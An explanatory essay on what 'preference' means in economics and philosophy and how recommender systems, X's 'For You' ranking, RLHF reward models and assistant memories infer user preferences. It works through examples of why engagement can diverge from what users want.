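# Inferred user preferences: whether AI systems should act on them, and whether preference is the right concept for predicting behaviour

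## What is a preference?

A music-streaming service is a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for a user from a large stock. Suppose one of its users has spent most evenings of the past year playing the dance tracks she liked at school. The service has recorded this and keeps playing her more of them. But she tells anyone who asks that she is tired of those tracks and wants to get to know jazz.

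Like this service, many systems now record what people do, infer what those people prefer, and act on the result. This raises the questions of whether a system should act on such inferences, and whether preference is a good concept for predicting behaviour, given that much of psychology works with attitudes, goals and habits instead. Neither question can be answered clearly until "preference" has a clear meaning, and in the listener's case "what she prefers" could mean at least four different things.

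### A comparison between options

In everyday speech the word covers liking something, favouring it and picking it. Philosophers and economists use it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, which sets it apart from the claim that X simply is better than Y. And it is comparative, so "she likes jazz" does not yet report a preference. The economist Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, makes the same point about his motorcycle: tell someone that you prefer to ride it, and they can fairly ask what you prefer it to. A preference, then, is a comparative state or pattern: a person ranks one option over another, or tends to choose it. (Philosophers and economists disagree about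 whether it is at bottom a state of mind or a regularity in behaviour, but the definitions below work on either view.)

The options need fuller descriptions than people usually give them. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Hausman writes that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer". He does have one at seven in the morning with cereal, and quite possibly the opposite one on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the description leaves out something that matters to the person, the preference will seem to flip whenever the setting changes. Our listener may rank dance tracks over jazz while running and the reverse on a Sunday morning, without changing their mind.

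People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Economists usually use "preference" to mean a ranking that takes everything into account. A listener might rank a dance track above a jazz record for its beat, but below it for its playing. Her preference between the two, in this sense, is how she ranks them when she considers both the beat and the playing.

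### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

Economists write x ≽ y to mean that a person either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, she strictly prefers x. If both hold, she is indifferent. These comparisons form a ranking if they are complete, meaning that x ≽ y or y ≽ x holds for any two options, and transitive, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

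*Completeness* means that the person can compare any two options x and y: either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Someone who is indifferent between two options has still compared them, unlike someone who has no view. Border remarks that if he were offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, he might have no feeling at all about how the two compare. Such gaps are common and often harmless. For example, someone who knows which of five albums she likes best can choose without ranking the other four.

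*Transitivity* means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The "money pump" is the usual illustration of why it matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. Transitivity also applies to indifference, but people can violate it there because they cannot sense very small differences. If a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours. A drinker may therefore be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last.

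When a person's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, a *utility function* can represent them. Hausman explains this with a sheet of lined paper. Write the options on it with preferred ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Completeness gives every option a row, and transitivity keeps any option from landing on two rows. Now number the rows in any way you like, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. That numbering is a utility function u, and it has the property that

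u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

If the listener ranks jazz over dance tracks and dance tracks over silence, then 3, 2, 1 will do as utilities, and so will 900, 12, 0.5. Only the order carries information. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, and it would be a mistake to explain her choice of jazz by the greater amount of utility in it, since the number merely records that jazz is on a higher row. (For infinite sets of options there is a further technical condition, continuity, which rules out certain rankings that no list of numbers can capture.)

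Numbers that also measure the strength of a preference are harder to assign. The standard method uses gambles, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. We can give jazz the value 1 and silence the value 0. If the listener is indifferent between dance tracks for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of jazz and a 30 per cent chance of silence, then dance tracks get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This assumes that she ranks gambles by their average utility.

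Researchers in machine learning usually call the same object a reward function. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of notes that connects economics with machine learning, lists the two terms as synonyms.

### Revealed, stated, considered and inferred

A *revealed preference* is a ranking inferred from a person's choices. Suppose the service showed the listener a jazz playlist and a dance playlist on one screen, and she tapped the dance playlist. By the usual interpretation, she revealed that she ranks dance tracks at least as high as jazz. This evidence includes both what she chose and what she could have chosen, and *Preferences and How to Learn Them* accordingly defines revealed data as pairs of a choice set and the option chosen from it. A play count leaves out the choice set. If the tracks played one after another while she cooked, she was not shown a set of options at all. A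 play count measures engagement, the recorded use of an item, and we need evidence to know how well engagement tracks what people want.

Even when the available options are recorded, it can be hard to tell what counts as one choice. Border imagines eating a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, all from the same cafeteria. These could be three choices from the same menu, which would suggest that he ranks the dishes equally, or a single choice to vary his meals over the week. A listener's choices over several evenings are ambiguous in the same way.

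Her *stated preference* is the ranking or rating she gives when asked. She says she prefers jazz to dance tracks. The asker can request a full ranking, a top three, or a score for each item. If her preferences are only an order, then four stars for one item and two for another show that she prefers the first, but not by how much.

Her *considered preference* is what she would want with adequate information, time and self-control. Some authors call it a "normative", "ideal" or "reflective" preference. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the preferences a person would hold after thorough deliberation, "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood", and with no errors of reasoning. The listener's considered preference may differ from the high-minded one she states. After a month of jazz, she might conclude that she had liked the idea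 of it more than the music. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, and according to the encyclopedia there is no easy way to work one out from the preferences a person actually has.

An *inferred preference* is a system's estimate of what a person wants, based on her behaviour, her words or the behaviour of similar people. It belongs to the service, unlike the other three kinds of preference, which are the listener's own. The system might be estimating what she would pick from a menu, say she wants, or want on reflection, and designers do not always specify which. The estimate also has to allow for noise, since people tap the wrong thing and change their minds. When the service plays another dance track, it is acting on a preference inferred almost entirely from her past plays.

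### Samuelson's proposal

The idea of revealed preference dates to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer choice on choices alone.

In the nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and that the amount of pleasure on offer explains what they do. On that view, X was preferable to Y only because it yielded more pleasure. But nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so in the early 1900s Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should say only which amounts were larger or smaller. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and argued for removing measured quantities of utility from economics altogether. They still thought of preferences as evaluations in people's heads, though, which was becoming an awkward basis for a science in the 1930s. Empiricist philosophers held that scientific terms should be tied to observation,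 and other people can observe a purchase but not a feeling. Many psychologists were also replacing talk of mental states with talk of behaviour.

Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He worked with prices and budgets. Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper spends 10 on 6 loaves and 2 cheeses. She could have bought 3 loaves and 3 cheeses for 9, so she has selected the first basket over the second. Samuelson's postulate is that she does not also select the second over the first. If she buys the second basket on another day, the first must therefore cost more than she is spending. Her purchase fits the postulate if loaves cost 2 and cheeses cost 1, since the second basket costs 9 and the first costs 14. It would violate the postulate if loaves cost 1 and cheeses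 cost 4, since she would be spending 15 when she could have bought the first basket for 14.

In symbols, if she buys basket x⁰ at prices p⁰ and a different basket x¹ at prices p¹, then

p⁰·x¹ ≤ p⁰·x⁰ implies p¹·x⁰ > p¹·x¹,

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Nothing in the rule mentions what the shopper feels, or requires anyone to ask her.

Samuelson himself may not have meant to exclude the mind as fully as the slogan suggests. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) reviews his work from 1936 to 1940 and finds the familiar picture of him as a committed behaviourist misleading. According to Moscati, from about mid-1938 Samuelson was arguing for an approach that kept utility as a ranking of options.

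### The weak axiom of revealed preference

Samuelson's postulate can be stated without prices in a general form that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y alone from any set that also contains x.

Suppose a guest is offered tea or coffee and takes tea. The next day the guest is offered tea, coffee or juice and takes coffee. Assume that the guest takes exactly one drink each time and that there are no ties. No single ranking can account for both choices, because the first requires tea to be above coffee and the second requires coffee to be above both tea and juice. In terms of utility, we would need u(tea) > u(coffee) and u(coffee) > u(tea), which is impossible wherever juice is ranked. Adding juice reversed the order of tea and coffee, even though the guest did not take the juice.

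The guest's choices are inconsistent only under certain assumptions. A guest who was indifferent between tea and coffee could take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without inconsistency, so formal versions of the axiom let a person "choose" several options at once. The guest's tastes must also stay the same between the two days, and so must the options. Someone who wanted to save the ranking could remove the contradiction by treating "coffee when juice is on offer" as a different drink from "coffee when it isn't". But then no pattern of choice could ever count as inconsistent, so Hausman holds that the theory needs some principle about which differences between options count.

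It can be reasonable to violate the weak axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate the axiom in the same way as the tea drinker's. Choices can also satisfy the axiom and look absurd, because it requires only consistency. Border describes a person with a terror of odd numbers who takes 2 dollars over 1,001 dollars, and 1,001 dollars over 1, which is a consistent ranking.

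Consistent choices can let us recover the kind of ranking described in the earlier sections. If we observe a person's choices from every finite set of options, and they always choose something, the weak axiom guarantees a complete and transitive ranking that puts what they chose from each set at the top of that set. If the ranking is also continuous, a utility function can represent it, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* sets out. When the record of choices is incomplete, the weak axiom no longer guarantees such a ranking. Suppose a person is only offered drinks in pairs, and takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No two of those choices conflict, so the weak axiom holds, but the three form a cycle that no transitive ranking fits. Offering all three drinks at once would expose the problem, because whichever one the person took, they would already have passed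 it over for another. Real records are always incomplete, and for them economists have a strong axiom that rules out cycles of any length.

### Two jobs for one concept

Hausman notes that economists use preferences for two purposes. To describe and predict behaviour, they treat a person's choices as governed by her preference ranking. To advise on policy, they aim to help people move up their rankings.

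Predicting a person's choices is easy to confuse with judging her welfare. Econlib's popular biography of Samuelson describes his goal in 1938 as being able to tell, from a consumer's choices, whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Hausman describes the work as only a theory of choice. The difference matters because a prediction can be right about what a person will do next without showing how well her life is going. Border allows that a person may want something and choose it without getting any pleasure from it. Supplying more of it would then do her no good. People also choose out of concern for others, or from manners or principle. A host who concluded that Erna prefers no apple to an apple would correctly predict what she does the next time one apple is left, but would be wrong about what to pack for her lunch.

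The music service could be in the same position. Its record of the past year may predict very well that the listener will tap the dance playlist tonight but still be a poor guide to what it should offer her. Her considered preference, if anyone could find it out, might be a better guide to that, though it might predict her choice less accurately.

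## How do AI systems infer what users want?

The music service must use a year of a listener's plays to score every track in its catalogue, including thousands the listener has never heard. Social media feeds and AI assistants have a similar task but use different data. For each system, we can ask what it observes, what it predicts, and at what step its designers start calling something a preference.

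### From plays to predicted preferences

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of many users. It needs no descriptions of the items, so a music service can use it without labelling tracks by genre. Early systems looked for users with similar histories, or for items that the same people tended to rate alike. A later method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reported that it had outperformed the older methods in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

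Ratings let people express dislike, but many services have few of them and a great deal of behaviour. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, published in 2008, adapted the method to a television recommender that had only viewing records. They wrote r for the number of times a user had watched a show, so that 0.7 meant 70 per cent of it and 2 meant twice through. They then split r into two quantities:

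- p, which they called the user's preference, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise.
- c, their confidence in that value of p, is 1 + 40r. (They found that 40 worked well on their data.)

More viewing therefore raises the model's confidence that someone likes a show but leaves the preference at 1. Hu and colleagues chose this because someone may watch her favourite film only once, but tune in every week to a series she merely quite likes. Even a full viewing is uncertain evidence, because the viewer may have fallen asleep or just stayed on the channel after the previous show. A zero, meaning she never watched the show, is even weaker evidence of dislike, since she may never have heard of it. But they could not drop the zeros, because most of the evidence of dislike must be among them.

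Here is the method applied to three users and three playlists, with invented play counts.

| | School Disco | Club Classics | Late Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener | 2 plays: p = 1, c = 81 | 0 plays: p = 0, c = 1 | 0 plays: p = 0, c = 1 |
| Ben | 1 play: p = 1, c = 41 | 1 play: p = 1, c = 41 | 0 plays: p = 0, c = 1 |
| Cleo | 0 plays: p = 0, c = 1 | 0 plays: p = 0, c = 1 | 3 plays: p = 1, c = 121 |

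Each user gets a vector x and each item a vector y. The predicted preference is their dot product x·y, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The computer looks for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum penalises wrong predictions in every cell of the table, more heavily where confidence is high. The second part penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. I set λ to zero below to leave the second part out of the arithmetic.

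Suppose the playlists currently have the vectors (1, 0) for School Disco, (1, 0) for Club Classics and (0, 1) for Late Jazz. We might read the two positions as "dance" and "jazz", though the method has no such labels and has to find the numbers by itself. If the listener's vector is (a, b), her row of the table contributes

81(1 − a)² + 1(0 − a)² + 1(0 − b)².

This is smallest when b = 0 and a = 81/82, or about 0.99. Her predicted preference for Club Classics, which she has never played, is therefore 0.99, and her predicted preference for Late Jazz is 0. If every cell had equal confidence, a would be only 0.5, because the absence of plays for Club Classics would count as much as her plays of School Disco.

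The computer then holds the users' vectors fixed and recalculates the items'. Ben's vector comes out as (1, 0) and Cleo's as (0, 1). Club Classics moves from (1, 0) to about (0.98, 0), because Ben's play pulls its first number towards 1 and the listener's missing play pulls it slightly down. The listener's predicted preference for it falls from 0.988 to 0.965. The computer alternates between users and items until the numbers settle. Hu and colleagues typically needed about ten rounds, with vectors of 20 to 200 numbers, and then recommended the available items with the highest predictions.

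This method uses the word "preference" from the first step, where it records a play as p = 1. That value shows only that the listener played something, not that she preferred it to something else. The service ranks the options at the last step, when it sorts its predictions. In the example, it puts Club Classics far above Late Jazz because the listener has never played jazz, and neither has Ben, whose plays most resemble hers. She says she is tired of dance tracks and wants jazz, so the ranking is the reverse of what she asked for.

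Some designers also treat the prediction as a measure of how much the item benefits the user. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) do this as an explicit simplification. They call the dot product the user's "affinity" for an item and, "for now", equate affinity with utility. They write that this assumes the estimates are accurate, tastes stay fixed, and the model works for items unlike any it has seen, and that none of these assumptions holds in practice. They add that how much a user benefits from a recommender depends on her use of it over a long period, so the match between a user and a single item cannot measure it.

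### Reading the history in order

The table would look the same whether the listener had played School Disco in January and nothing since, or had discovered it yesterday. Newer recommenders take a user's recent actions in order and predict what she will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a system of this kind. In the May 2026 documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from the company xAI's Grok-1. The system first narrows a vast number of posts to a manageable set of candidates. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts by strangers, it turns her engagement history into one vector and each post into another, then picks the posts with the highest dot products.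 This is the same arithmetic as in the playlist example, except that a network now computes the user's vector from her recent activity. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the version released in January 2026 drew on the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. On such a system, a listener who took up jazz this month could see her recommendations change quickly.

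Generative recommenders resemble language models even more closely. Each item is given a code of a few symbols, and the model is trained to produce the code of the user's next item, one symbol at a time. It can therefore generate a recommendation directly, whereas older systems score a list of candidates. (X's ranking model, as documented in May, does score candidates.) Both designs are still trained mostly on records of behaviour to predict the next action. The computation doesn't require a quantity called preference, although people may use the word for whatever the model has learned.

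### Adding up predicted responses

A feed has several possible next actions to predict. For each candidate post, X's model outputs the probability of 15 responses, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, sharing and lingering on the post. Four of the 15 are negative: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X then combines the probabilities into a score:

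score = Σ weight × P(response)

A feed provides better evidence of what a user passes over than Hu and colleagues had, because the platform can record which posts it displayed. However, the user may not have looked at them.

The weights determine how much each response counts. X published its working values in August 2026. According to Antipov's (2026) news report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying a link to the post 20. Three years earlier, the proportions were quite different. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who worked out from the documentation of the time that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets.

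We can score two posts for the same user with both sets of weights. Post A is a provocative claim about cyclists and post B is a photograph of a heron. The probabilities are invented, and the scores count only likes, reposts and replies.

| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with 2023 weights (0.5, 1, 27) | Score with August 2026 weights (0.5, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 = **0.83** | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.15 = **0.17** |
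| Post B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.135 = **0.335** | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.025 = **0.225** |

The provocative claim comes out well ahead with the 2023 weights and the heron with the 2026 weights, although the predictions about the user are identical in both columns. Calling the top post "the one she prefers" relies on a weighting of replies relative to likes that she did not set and has probably never seen.

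The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will respond to a post in a given way, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. In August, many people read them instead as a list of the platform's values, and some concluded from the weight of −234 for a report that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a clarification to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post, that adds 0.025 to its score, while a chance of reporting it that is a thousand times smaller subtracts about 0.012. The weight for a report is large partly so that such a rare response can affect the score. Similarly, the 40-to-1 ratio between the weights for copying a link and liking does not mean that X considers one copied link as good as 40 likes.

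The platform also keeps changing the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already done so once since publishing its code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the releases, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by early December. I would treat this as one reader's account of the code. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, so whether the penalty became harsher, as he says, depends on which other weight it is compared with. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a given chance of "not interested" offsets slightly less chance of a like than before (the ratio fell from about 86 to 79), but more chance of a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

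Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. X would give a post with such a label no credit for the replies it expects the post to get, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched this rule on. If the rule is on, X is disregarding replies that its model may predict well, presumably because it doubts that they are worth much.

With X's scores, as with the utility functions of economic theory, adding a third option cannot change the order of the first two. X's ranking model evaluates each post without access to the others in the batch. Such scores could not represent a guest who chooses tea over coffee, but coffee over tea once juice is also on offer. According to X's documentation, the model works this way so that scores are consistent and can be stored and reused. This design is not evidence about whether users' own choices follow the same rule.

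Several later steps alter the order for reasons that have little to do with any one user. According to Antipov, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, moves similar posts apart, and boosts some new posts by small accounts. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. In the example, if she followed the account that posted the provocative claim (post A) but not the one that posted the heron (post B), the heron's score would drop from 0.225 to 0.169, just below the claim's 0.17.

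Outsiders can check much of this on X because the company has published much of its ranking algorithm, although it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, 2026). Platforms can instead train ranking models on survey answers as well as behaviour. MySky, a feed for the network Bluesky, lets users inspect and change their own rankings (DiResta and Kramer, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, 2026).

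### Learning from which answer people pick

An assistant such as a chatbot writes a new answer each time instead of sorting existing items, and developers cannot easily write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for one: people compare answers, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, says that early papers called the method reinforcement learning from human preferences. The chapter's example of a comparison is deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, is better.

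What the developers observe is a choice: shown answers A and B to the same request, a person picked A. Unlike a play count, this record includes the alternative the person turned down. The *reward model* is a network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Its scores for the two answers give the probability that a person will pick A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

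Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training starts with more or less arbitrary scores and corrects them one comparison at a time. The usual penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. Suppose the model gives A a 0.73 chance. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, nearly three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27). After many comparisons, the model can also score answers that nobody has judged.

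These scores carry more information than the utilities in the listener's ranking of jazz, dance tracks and silence, where any numbers in the right order would do. Doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities, though adding 10 to each would not, because the probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. The formula also forces the gaps to add up. If people pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the model has to predict that they will pick A over C 88 per cent of the time, whether or not they do. If the data contain one comparison each of A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 per cent chance for each pair, as if people were indifferent, even if their preferences are strong.

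A gap is ambiguous in another way. A probability of 0.73 could mean that each person picks A about three times in four, or it could mean that 73 people in a hundred always pick A and the other 27 always pick B. The standard reward model fits the same numbers in both cases, but in the second, an assistant that maximises the reward will always give the minority the answer they like less.

Once the reward model is ready, it scores the assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The later method of direct preference optimisation applies the same choice formula to the assistant itself, so it needs no separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related idea, estimates a reward function from what people do, without asking them to compare anything. In ordinary RLHF, the "human preferences" are those of the people who made the comparisons, who may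 be paid raters or other users. A first-time user gets answers that suit those people, and the assistant has not yet inferred anything about her.

### Memories and profiles

Developers can tailor an assistant to one person without retraining it, by storing text about her and adding it to the model's input with each request. Saved memories are short notes such as "is vegetarian" or "prefers brief answers". The user may ask the assistant to remember something, or the software may save details from the conversation that seem likely to be useful. Past chats are a larger and less organised source. The software can search them for passages relevant to the current request, or summarise them in advance. Together, the notes, passages and summaries form a plain-language profile of the user.

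Suppose our listener has had three conversations with an assistant. In one she asked for dance tracks for a school reunion. In another she wanted two tickets to a jazz concert for her father's birthday. In the third she wrote, "I'm sick of the music I always play, what should I try?" A program that summarises these chats might produce "enjoys dance music and jazz". But the first two requests were for occasions involving other people, so neither is good evidence of her own taste, and the summary leaves out the only request she made for herself. When she later asks for something to listen to on the train, the model receives this summary and may suggest a mixture of dance music and jazz.

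An assistant that keeps notes on a user makes inferences when it decides what to keep, turns a single request into a general trait, chooses which notes to retrieve, and applies them to a new question. None of these steps has to produce a number like p or r that a developer could compare with later choices. A note that reads "prefers brief answers" may record the user's own instruction or a guess from two occasions when she was in a hurry. Unless the software also stores where the note came from, the assistant will treat both alike.

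A profile in words can record that a listener is tired of dance tracks and wants to get to know jazz, which a table of play counts cannot express. If the same company ran both the assistant and the music service, it would have her statement in one record and a year of dance tracks in the other, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each.

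## Does what people click on show what they want?

A company that holds both the listener's statement and her plays has good reasons to rely on the plays. They arrive by the thousand and require no extra effort from her, whereas few people will rate songs or adjust settings for an app that takes up a small part of their day. Her statement may also be less reliable than it sounds, because she may have been in an unusual mood when she asked for jazz, or may like to think of herself as a jazz listener. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues write in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming lowbrow ones.

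Suppose a streaming service recommended only what its subscribers say they want, and more of them cancelled. It would seem more natural to conclude that they had described their tastes badly than that they had really wanted to stop subscribing. Cancelling is also behaviour, and it is fairly deliberate, since people have to decide whether the service is worth another month's fee. A subscription company therefore has a reason to offer what people will keep paying for, even when it differs from what they say they want.

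### What happens when a service ignores past behaviour

An experiment by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba suggests that past clicks are useful evidence of what people want. It involved 555,800 customers on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. One group saw the usual personalised recommendations on the app's homepage. For the other group, the algorithm could not use demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases, so it recommended popular products. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, report that customers clicked on 4.5 per cent of the recommended products in the first group and 1.1 per cent in the second. Average spending through the recommendations was 81 per cent lower in the second group.

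That figure overstates the loss because it leaves out what people bought by searching. Customers with the worse recommendations searched more, and their extra spending through search offset about 53 per cent of the shortfall. Search was also a much larger channel to begin with, so Yuan and colleagues' averages imply that total spending across the two channels fell by only about 5 per cent.

The extra searches are good evidence that Alibaba had inferred something real about what customers wanted, because people made an effort to find the sort of thing the algorithm would have shown them. In categories such as clothing, where the second group saw 90 per cent fewer recommended products, customers looked at 9 per cent more products through search. When the missing products were of a kind they had clicked on before, they also typed longer and more specific queries. *The Value of Personal Data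 in Internet Commerce*, which describes the same experiment, reports that niche merchants suffered most, as one would expect when bestsellers replace personal recommendations.

Netflix has not switched off its recommender in this way, but Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, simulated what would happen if it did. They fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. In the model, a title's appeal to a user depends on how well it matches her viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears prominently on her homepage. Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random in order to learn from the results, which let the researchers estimate the bonus separately from the match. They then calculated how often people would watch anything at all on a given day under three simpler systems:

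| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the older method described earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The authors all worked for Netflix, as employees or as a contractor, but they tested the model against a real experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed more of certain kinds of title to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

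In the simulation, even random recommendations reduce engagement on Netflix by only about a sixth, probably because users can still search and continue shows they have started. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. A person may watch more because she has found better films or because she finds it harder to stop, and their model does not distinguish the two.

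### How engagement can rise while utility falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could assume the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Kleinberg and colleagues model the same problem on a social media feed. They assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

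The user in the model has two selves. Her deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as her real ones. Her impulsive self responds only to the item in front of her. She scrolls through items one at a time, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her deliberate self, for as long as she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever she could be doing instead.
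- q is the chance, after each item, that her deliberate self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, she is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her after subtracting what she gives up. In the second, she has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to hook her. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

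expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, she foresees this and does not open the app, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that the platform can change its mix of content. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the model.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility per session |
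|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix | 0 | 0.8 | 5 + 0 = **5** | 5 − 0 = **5** |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 + 3 = **8** | 5 − 3 = **2** |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 + 0 = **8** | 8 − 0 = **8** |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0** (14 if she came) | **0** (−4 if she came) |

The second and third mixes both lengthen her sessions from 5 items to 8, but one cuts her utility by more than half and the other raises it by more than half. A platform that tested both and measured only session length would judge them equally successful. If it kept making the feed harder to leave, her sessions would reach 10 items and a visit would be worth nothing to her. If it went any further, she would quit, and the platform would be surprised because her long sessions had made her look like one of its most engaged users.

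A platform should not necessarily remove everything that is hard to stop watching, because some of it, such as funny videos, may also be better. Suppose that an item's value rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55 and her sessions last about 6 items. Her utility rises with session length up to that point, then falls to zero as sessions lengthen to about 14 items.

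The model is also a partial answer to the argument from cancellations. Our user keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth more than nothing to her, so she stays with the mix that gives her 2 just as she stays with the one that gives her 8. A cancellation shows that the platform had become worse than her alternatives, but her staying shows only that it hasn't, and it may still be serving her rather badly.

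Someone might object that the model assumes from the start that the deliberate self is the real one. It assigns no value to the three extra items in the second row, although the user may have laughed at all of them. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about taking the long-run self's point of view, which seems right for a user who regrets her evening but less clearly right for one who enjoyed a lazy hour. The model also can't establish how often real feeds resemble the second row, though it does show that we couldn't find out from session length alone.

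### The smart pantry and the tired radiologist

The same three researchers and Jens Ludwig later argued in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) that the problem extends far beyond social media. They describe a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It always reorders milk on time, and it introduces him to foods he turns out to like. But he has a weakness for Doritos, which he used to manage by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how fast he finishes them and orders large bags, then more of those. It predicts very accurately what he will eat, but he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to.

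They call this an inversion problem. The designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference, but their data contain only behaviour, so they have to infer the state from the behaviour. More data about his eating would, by itself, only improve the prediction that he will finish the bag. The designers lack an account of how preferences and self-control together produce the eating.

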